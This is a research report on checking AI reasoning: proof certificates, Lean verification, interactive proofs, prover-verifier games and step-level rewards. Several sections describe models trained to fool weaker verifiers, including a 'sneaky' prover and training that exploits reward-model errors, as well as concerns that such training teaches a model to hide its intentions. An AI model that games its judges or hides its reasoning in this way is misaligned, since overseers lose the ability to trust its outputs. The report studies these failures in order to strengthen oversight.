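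A trained model may not be as good as that honest prover. Amit and colleagues therefore measure its verifiability, the probability that its answer to a random question passes. An answer that passes is either right or one of the rare false acceptances, so

share of right answers ≥ verifiability − ε.

For greatest common divisors, ε is zero.

They trained models in two ways. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples that contain a question, the right answer and an accepted proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and the verifier checks them. If an attempt passes, the weights θ change by

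θ ← θ + λ · Σ ∇ log p(token),

where λ sets the size of the step and the sum covers the tokens the model wrote. This makes the accepted attempt more likely. A rejected attempt changes nothing, so the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn this way.

Unlike answer-only reward, verifier feedback gives no reward for a correct answer if its proof fails verification. Amit and colleagues nonetheless regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as an implementation of verifier feedback.

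They tested the methods on a small model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In a third version, the training transcripts also included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm. The last two columns below follow from their results because no wrong answer can pass verification.

| Training | Right answers | Passing proofs | Predictive value of a failed proof | Base error rate |
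|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 35% | 1.4% |

The first model failed to prove its answer for 39.7% of pairs, but only 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so about 97% of its failed proofs accompanied a right answer. Even for the best model, nearly two-thirds of failed proofs did. Discarding every answer with a failed proof would remove all the errors, but it would also remove almost 40% of the first model's right answers.

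The model writes its answer before its certificate, so a mistake in the certificate can't affect the answer. Finding the divisor and finding the certificate seem to be partly separate skills, and the intermediate steps helped mostly with the certificate. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the training transcripts had included. The run with verifier feedback took over a month on a single graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate steps.

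### Proofs that no one has fully understood

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, the kernel, uses logical axioms to check the proof for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

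On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's AI model, Claude, has about 17 million lines. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

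Others repeated this work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in a public log that the central theorems depend only on three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and said it was correct.

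The proof is valid, but it doesn't yet work as an explanation. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result but noted that no human fully understands it. Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. The shorter version, less than half a percent of the original length, should help mathematicians study the argument, but it doesn't make the conclusion more certain.

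MYCIN's users also found its traces too long and detailed. This made the traces less useful for catching mistakes, because users had to judge the medical reasoning themselves. Lean checks the proof, so a reader can rely on the conclusion without following the steps, but the check doesn't show why the hypothesis is true.

### What a passing proof leaves open

A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean confirms the claim written at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. Small differences between the two can matter. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so it is easy to prove that 3 − 5 = 0, though anyone reading that as ordinary arithmetic would call it false.

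This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, written independently of Alpöge's proof. International Business Times reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the communities also checked the statement's wording.

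Most questions don't come with a formal statement that experts have already checked, so the model may have to write both the statement and the proof. Misstatements could be more common among accepted proofs than among all attempts, because a misstated theorem may be easier to prove. If a model misstates 10% of problems and proves 60% of those, but proves only 20% of the problems it states correctly, then 25% of its accepted proofs are for misstated problems.

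| | Stated correctly | Misstated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of finding a proof | 20% | 60% |
| Accepted proofs, as a share of all problems | 18% | 6% |

A quarter of the accepted proofs (6 out of 24) would then establish the wrong statement, even though the checker had made no mistake.

Other questions have no adequate formal statement. No one has a formal definition of what cancer looks like in a scan, so a proof checker can't establish a diagnosis from the pixels. A formal argument about the world also needs premises that the checker has to accept without proof. When Lyu and colleagues asked whether a pear would sink in water, the program compared a density of 0.6 for the pear with 1 for water. The interpreter could check that 0.6 is less than 1, but not that a pear has a density of 0.6. Lyu and colleagues suggest that many StrategyQA questions are difficult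 because they require recalling such facts, which makes a solver less useful.

A proof doesn't have to show how the model found its answer. The certificate (1, −1) for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is the same whether the model used Euclid's algorithm, remembered the answer or guessed it. The certificate guarantees that answer but gives no reason to trust the model on another pair. A faithful explanation could be more useful for predicting what the model will do next, even if the explanation's mathematics is wrong.

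### Checking a claim by asking questions

Some claims have no known certificate that a verifier could always check quickly, but a verifier can still test them by asking questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two networks that a prover claims are different, meaning that renumbering the points of one can't produce the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its numbering and asks the prover which one it was.

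If the networks really differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same apart from their numbering, the shuffled copy contains no clue about where it came from, and the prover has to guess. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability

2^(−k),

or about one in eight million after 23 rounds. The verifier gets strong evidence for the claim without learning what makes the networks different.

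Shu and colleagues used this framework to build Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents have to convince a verifier. Some tasks require a single certificate, and others require an exchange over several rounds. The rest use the practical tools Lean, Dafny (which checks programs against formal specifications) and DRAT (a format for proofs that a set of logical constraints has no solution). The table shows how many tasks two OpenAI models completed, averaged over three runs.

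| Kind of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny or DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

The benchmark generates only true claims, so a failed proof was never a sign that the claim was false. In an analysis of the multi-round tasks, Sol found the right method but still failed in 8 cases, and Terra did so in 7. Common problems included mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools.

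Dafny extends such checks to software, as long as someone can specify what a program should do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a wider range of claims, with a person as the verifier. For example, an organiser tests a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If there are J requirements and at least one conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict.

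Random checking can be a weak test. With 50 requirements and one conflict, 50 independent random checks would miss the conflict 36% of the time, so the organiser would do better to check every requirement once. Random checks work better when one error makes many of the possible checks fail. Zhang and colleagues mention Freivalds' test for a claimed matrix product C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less computation than multiplying A and B the usual way. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests.

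In their protocol, the person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or the time for checking runs out. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also increases the risk of rejecting a true one. If each of ten rounds has a 95% chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

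The guarantee against false claims also requires a known limit on how often each check accepts a false claim. The structure of the task provides this limit for a schedule or a matrix product, but not for an argument that a second language model judges. Zhang and colleagues simulated checks by a second language model on two sets of difficult exam questions, and found that answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

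## Training justifications to be checkable by a weaker judge

A second language model can judge arguments that no program can check, but nobody can prove how often it will accept a bad one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts soundness against every possible prover with an average error rate over some set of tasks. Researchers can usually measure only the average for a learned judge, and it may stop applying once they train a model to satisfy that judge, because the training changes what the model writes.

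### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, dealt with this by alternately training the judge and the model, an idea Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. They used school mathematics problems and two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, judged them. The verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

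Each round begins by training the verifier to score solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones. The verifier sees the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover.

The prover then trains with reinforcement learning in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. It should get high scores in both roles, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role, which is similar to Morgana's role in Merlin-Arthur classifiers. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data for the next round, and both models restart from their original weights.

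Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is:

| Role and answer | V′ above zero | V′ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | V′ | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −V′ | −1 |

A helpful solution with a right answer but a low score therefore earns −1, less than the −0.3 earned by a wrong one with V′ = 0.3. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized the right answer, which worked less well. They suspect the two roles drifted into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

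The sneaky role trains the verifier towards soundness. The helpful role trains the prover towards completeness, because a right answer gets a good reward only if the verifier accepts its justification.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that soundness and completeness are perfect exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the prover responds as well as possible. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

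### Human judges and the cost in accuracy

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky one needed more training before its wrong solutions scored as well as right ones. There is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover, but Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds.

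A comparison prover rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate than the helpful prover. But it began to write longer solutions, working each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable.

Seventy-five contractors then made almost 16,000 judgments of the models' solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many mistakes on the answer-only prover's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. They became faster and more accurate from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions, and eventually did about as well on them as on the starting model's solutions.

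Kirchner and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a false step would apparently have been marked as mistaken if the final answer was right. The results therefore measure how well a hurried reader can use the justification to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what a user wants to know.

Training with the prover-verifier game raised accuracy about half as much as rewarding the answer alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at roughly 60% with the game and 80% with answer-only reward. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

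The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think a prover may predict the mistakes of a similar model too easily, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

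### Fixing the answer before writing the account

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn the first model's reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver with a reward based only on its answer, then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new version of the solution. It is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and for scoring well with the verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator receives the reference answer so that it can argue for a different one.

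They used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game may look worse here than it should, because its prover had to write the checkable solution without any rough work first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its loss of accuracy. They ran no tests with people, so the evidence that the accounts are easier to check is limited to the training curves and samples that became shorter and more structured.

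This design largely gives up on making the explanation part of solving the problem. Correcting the explanation can't change the answer, and a mistake in it may come from the translator rather than the solver. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, but this doesn't test whether it reflects how the solver reached that answer. Wick and Thompson proposed the same division of labour for expert systems in 1992.

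Some coupling between justification and answer can remain, because the translator works from the solver's solution and may carry its mistakes into the justification. The coupling also depends on wrong answers being harder for the translator to justify, and its training partly works against that. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the experiments, a more convincing justification of a wrong answer received a lower reward, but one that scored below average received a flat penalty that was worse still. The reward for justifying a wrong answer was therefore highest when the justification was slightly more convincing than average.

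Kim and Lee's verifier can accept a wrong answer, unlike the check for greatest common divisors, so it matters where the account came from. Their design has the separate advantage of not training the solver's own reasoning to satisfy a judge. Kirchner and colleagues, like Lanham in 2022, worried that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

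A judge can also score each step of a solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison between feedback on the steps and feedback on the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K problems. An outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. A process reward model learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

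| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Predictive value of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers, then majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Reward for final answers, then choice by outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 62% |
| Reward from outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 74% |
| Human solutions, then reward from outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 81% |
| Human solutions, then reward from process model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 80% |

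The last column is an estimate from the other two. Uesato and colleagues treat the final answer as the last step, so every wrong answer contains a wrong step. Because the raters often disagreed, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the first row could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, which puts the predictive value between 49% and 80%.

The second and third rows differ in what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Rewarding the outcome model's score instead of the final answer more than halved the rate of wrong steps, as judged by human raters who had no part in the reward. So training against a learned judge can improve the actual validity of the steps. The outcome model was trained only to predict whether final answers were correct, but its scores agreed more closely with people's marks on the steps than with those outcomes.

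*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect. It rewards a verifier only for predicting whether a solution's outcome is right, and the verifier also gets better at judging steps. The argument applies when the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the verifier has to reason to predict it.

Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of solutions to competition problems. Their process model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. When the model chose the best of many solutions, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On newer exam questions, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%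 for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues also found evidence that solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning harm an outcome model's training, because checking only the final answer labels them as good. When the large process model labeled whole solutions instead, a smaller outcome model became noticeably better at choosing among solutions. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions against the judge, so their results don't show how reliable the judge would be if that model were trained to satisfy it.

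### Proofs that a model checks itself

A proof problem has no separate answer to compare with a key, so the whole reward has to come from a learned judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the issues in a proof and score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward during training depended on how close its score was to the one mathematicians had given the same proof.

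Under this reward, as under answer-only reward, the verifier could earn full marks with an invalid justification. Given a flawed proof, it could choose the right score and invent a flaw to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws existed and warranted the score. When they added its rating to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

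They then trained a proof writer to assess its own work. Previously, it had tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. If the verifier scores a proof s, the writer scores it s′, and the meta-verifier rates the writer's self-assessment m, the reward for a properly formatted response is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer accurately explains why it fails, and nothing if the writer claims it is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

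For each of the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually found real flaws in its own proofs, so a failed self-check was a useful sign that a proof was flawed.

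Repeated checks help only if the verifier has some chance of detecting the flaw. If that chance is 10% per check and the checks are independent, all 64 checks will miss the flaw about 0.1% of the time. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced all of the mathematicians' scores. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

### Steps that a source text supports

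Step rewards also apply outside mathematics, where a step may be a claim about a document. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions about a passage. The paper calls a sentence faithful if the passage supports it, which is closer to what this report calls validity. On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers 67% of the time, but only 6% of its chains consisted entirely of supported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences were irrelevant. When the researchers counted only the steps that mattered to the answer, 39% of the chains were fully supported.

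Some of these false steps came from misreadings that could cause errors on other questions. Nie and colleagues took reasoning chains that reached right answers but contained unsupported statements, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those statements. Two small models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of the new questions. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

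FaithRL uses a small model to check whether a passage supports each sentence in the reasoning chain. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence earns +1 and each unsupported one earns −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole response gets a single reward based on the answer. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also tries again from the point just before it, so training can directly compare the two continuations.

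| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Answers supported by the passage | Accuracy (overlap with reference answer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Answer-only reward | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| FSPO, an earlier method with step scores | 69.5% | 54.2% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |

Answer-only reward oddly lowered accuracy, and the comparison with that baseline may overstate FaithRL's advantage. The comparison with FSPO is more informative. Nie and colleagues also report that FaithRL reduced unsupported steps in the chains, while answer-only reward made them more common.

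### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Most reasoning models were not trained with a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful these models' reasoning is to such a reader. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. They then gave weak models the first part of a trace that had led to a right answer and had them finish the problem. A reasoning model's "transfer utility" is the weak models' average accuracy over starting portions of every length.

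More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh on transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on transfer utility. The rankings changed little when Roytburg and colleagues removed the portions in which the right answer had already appeared, so the weak models were not just copying it.

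They then had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained an error that another model had planted and carried through to the answer. Others were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. The table gives the average of the judges' accuracy on right traces and their accuracy on wrong traces, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Mathematics, planted | Mathematics, natural | Law-school logic, planted | Law-school logic, natural | Science, planted | Science, natural |
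|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 86.5% | 79.3% | 64.6% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-3 (7 billion) | 85.2% | 70.4% | 65.1% | 81.4% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 40.0% | 50.1% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% |

Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the mathematics problems alone, so it was much better at checking than at solving. On graduate-level science, all three judges did little better than guessing. A judge can redo a calculation from the trace, but a claim about chemistry may depend on a fact that the judge doesn't know and the trace doesn't establish.

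The average for mathematics combines very different results for the models being judged. Phi-3-Mini caught 83% of the planted errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces and 81% of the natural ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it caught 77% of the planted errors but only 35% of the natural ones. Tests with planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a judge will catch a strong model's own mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues also report the judges' precision, the share of rejected traces that were wrong. This measures how well perceived invalidity predicts error, but it also depends on how many of the judged traces are wrong. On natural errors in mathematics, Phi-3-Mini's precision was 89% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 72% for GPT-OSS-120B's. Across models, precision in mathematics was strongly correlated with transfer utility (0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). Longer traces explain part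 of the correlation for natural errors, and neither correlation shows that training for transfer utility would make mistakes easier to catch.

Step rewards may not help with this, because a step can be correct and still leave out what a weaker reader needs. Among problems that all 12 models solved, a process reward model's scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

### Validity and persuasiveness

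A simple calculation shows how training against a judge can improve both. Suppose 70% of a model's justifications are valid, and the judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 6% of the invalid ones. Suppose training then makes each accepted justification ten times as likely relative to each rejected one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid justifications | 70% | 93% |
| Invalid justifications that the judge accepts | 6% | 39% |
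| Invalid share of accepted justifications | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The model's reasoning is much better, and an accepted justification is as trustworthy as before. But the judge now misses 39% of the invalid justifications, because training mostly removed the ones the judge could catch. This assumes that the model only uses justifications it could already write. If it learns new kinds of flawed argument that the judge accepts, the last row gets worse too.

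Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded the prover only for its verifier score. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually prevented it for all 8,000 training steps. A small pilot study found that people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

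The successful cases all had some other constraint. Kirchner and colleagues' main reward and FaithRL's reward both depend on whether the answer is right as well as on the judge. Uesato and colleagues used comparatively little training, at most five rounds of imitating the solutions that the reward model scored highest. Shao and colleagues kept producing new labels as the proofs became harder to check.

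*VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a process reward model as the main reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared type. Persuasive wording can't affect this check, but it covers only what the declaration specifies, so a step that should return a whole number can return the wrong one and still pass.

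In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as the prover learned to get past the small verifier. This gives some reason to doubt that a different judge, or a person, would catch the invalid justifications that the first judge has come to accept. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

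## Tests where every step can be checked by machine

When a judge accepts flawed arguments, researchers count them as valid and misestimate how often invalid justifications come with wrong answers. To avoid this, some researchers have trained small models on artificial tasks in which a program can check every step as well as the answer. The program can then count all four combinations of valid or invalid reasoning and right or wrong answers.

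### Replaying a search through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random weights, so the mazes were their only training data. Before giving a path, which the researchers call a plan, each model wrote a trace in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm.

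A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. It scores each cell by

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. The search ends when it closes the goal.

Suppose the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (3, 1). The cell (2, 1) is one step from the start and one from the goal, so its f is 2. The cell (1, 2) is also one step from the start but three from the goal, so its f is 4. A* has to close (2, 1) first because its f is lower.

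The validator replays the model's trace, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if, for example, the model opens a wall cell, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or closes (1, 2) while (2, 1) is still open. Another check follows the plan through the maze to see whether it reaches the goal without hitting a wall.

This standard of validity is stricter than requiring the trace to support the plan. Closing (1, 2) too early breaks the rules of A*, but it only wastes a step, and the search can still find a path. Some invalid traces are therefore harmless, which makes invalidity a weaker sign of a wrong plan.

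One model trained on 500,000 mazes produced valid traces for 97.7% of its correct plans on new mazes of the same kind. A separate model trained on 50,000 mazes produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct plans on familiar mazes and 51.8% on the longest ones.

### Checking arithmetic against the problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

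All the arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct trace is:

ilea per manatee: w = 18

manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21

glands per manatee: Q = A = 21

organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16

organs per marsh: z = A · m = 336, which becomes 14

The checker compares the inputs of each step with the quantities that step should use. It also verifies that the trace defines every name before using it, that the arithmetic is correct and that the last step gives the quantity in the question. If the model wrote m = A + w, the result would still be 16, because A and Q are both 21. The checker would reject the step anyway, because adding manatees to ilea doesn't give the number of organs in a manatee.

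The checker can also miss errors, because it verifies which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one trace, the model used the right six numbers but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace passed the check even though its answer was wrong.

The main model had 124 million parameters and trained only on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five). The researchers then gave it 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The share of right answers with invalid traces was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

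### From right answers to invalid traces

These percentages are the share of right answers that had invalid traces. A reader who has found a mistake in a trace needs to know the share of invalid traces that had wrong answers, which can be very different. At 15 operations, 20 of the 4,047 right answers (0.5%) had invalid traces. But there were only 49 invalid traces in all, so 41% of them had right answers.

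The full counts give the predictive value of invalidity at each length.

| Operations | Invalid traces | Of these, wrong answers | Predictive value of invalidity | Base error rate | Error rate after a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49 | 29 | 59% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 810 | 554 | 68% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
| 21 | 1,193 | 796 | 67% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| 22 | 1,774 | 1,179 | 66% | 32.2% | 6.1% |
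| 23 | 2,361 | 1,611 | 68% | 42.0% | 6.3% |

The predictive value stays at about two-thirds from 20 operations to 23, even though the share of right answers with invalid traces quadruples. It stays stable because right and wrong answers with invalid traces both become more common at about the same rate. The value for 15 operations is fairly close to that, but it is less certain because it rests on only 49 traces.

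The comparison with the base error rate changes much more. At 15 operations, answers with an invalid trace are wrong about 50 times as often as answers overall. At 23 operations, they are wrong only 1.6 times as often, because so many answers are wrong anyway.

The ordinary correlation coefficient between validity and correctness, computed from Puduppully and colleagues' counts, is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23. They describe the correlation as dropping on longer problems, and it does fall after 20 operations, but it is no lower at 23 than at 15. Even on the longest problems, answers with invalid traces were wrong about eleven times as often as answers with valid ones. Because these problems are all the same length, the difference can't simply come from longer problems causing both invalid traces and wrong answers.

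A user who discarded every answer with an invalid trace would lose more right answers as the number of operations rose. At 15 operations, the user would lose 0.5% of the right answers and remove 59% of the errors. At 23, the user would lose nearly a third of the right answers and remove 94% of the errors.

The experiment can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, since every problem with more than 15 operations was both longer and outside the training range. Doubling the number of training steps only raised the share of right answers with valid traces from 68% to 71% on problems with 23 operations.

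### How right answers survive wrong steps

The published breakdown of the errors accounts for most of the right answers that followed invalid traces.

| What happened | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A step used the wrong quantity, but the value was the same | 130 | 234 |
| A wrong value was later multiplied by zero | 61 | 119 |
| A wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still matched | 5 | 20 |
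| A wrong value was never used again | 1 | 4 |
| The checker couldn't parse the trace | 54 | 352 |
| Other | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 256 | 750 |

One problem defined a quantity as 7 more than the number of organs in an owl. The model instead added 7 to the number of cells in an owl, but both counts were zero, so the sum was the same. In another problem, the model got 15 for a quantity that should have been 6. The question asked for 9 times the difference between that quantity and another defined as 5 more than it, so the mistake didn't change the answer.

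Many of these coincidences arise because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23. Two unrelated quantities often have the same value, and zeros are so common that a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. If none of the mistakes in the first two rows had led to a right answer, the predictive value would have been 92% at 20 operations and 83% at 23. Ordinary arithmetic has fewer such coincidences, so a wrong input would be more likely to make the answer wrong.

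The traces that the checker couldn't parse are harder to interpret. In one, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined only a lowercase u, but the value it needed was zero and the answer was right. A person might treat this as a typo. Almost none of the invalid traces with right answers have such errors at 15 operations, but nearly half do at 23.

None of the invalid traces behind right answers failed because of an arithmetic mistake, so redoing the sums alone would not have revealed their flaws. At 20 operations, 78% of these traces passed every check a reader could make without looking back at the problem.

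### Reinforcement learning on mazes

Training that rewards only the answer can weaken the link between valid traces and correct answers. Stechly and colleagues took a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls and trained it further with GRPO, rewarding correct plans. On new mazes of that kind, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

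These percentages put a ceiling on the predictive value of invalidity. Before reinforcement learning, 43.8% of plans were wrong and 10.6% were right but had invalid traces. If every wrong plan had an invalid trace, the predictive value would be

43.8 / (43.8 + 10.6) = 80.5%.

After reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives 10.9 / (10.9 + 50.4), so 17.8% of invalid traces came with a wrong plan, compared with a base error rate of 10.9%. Invalid traces had been a fairly good sign of a wrong plan before this training, but afterward they usually came with a correct one.

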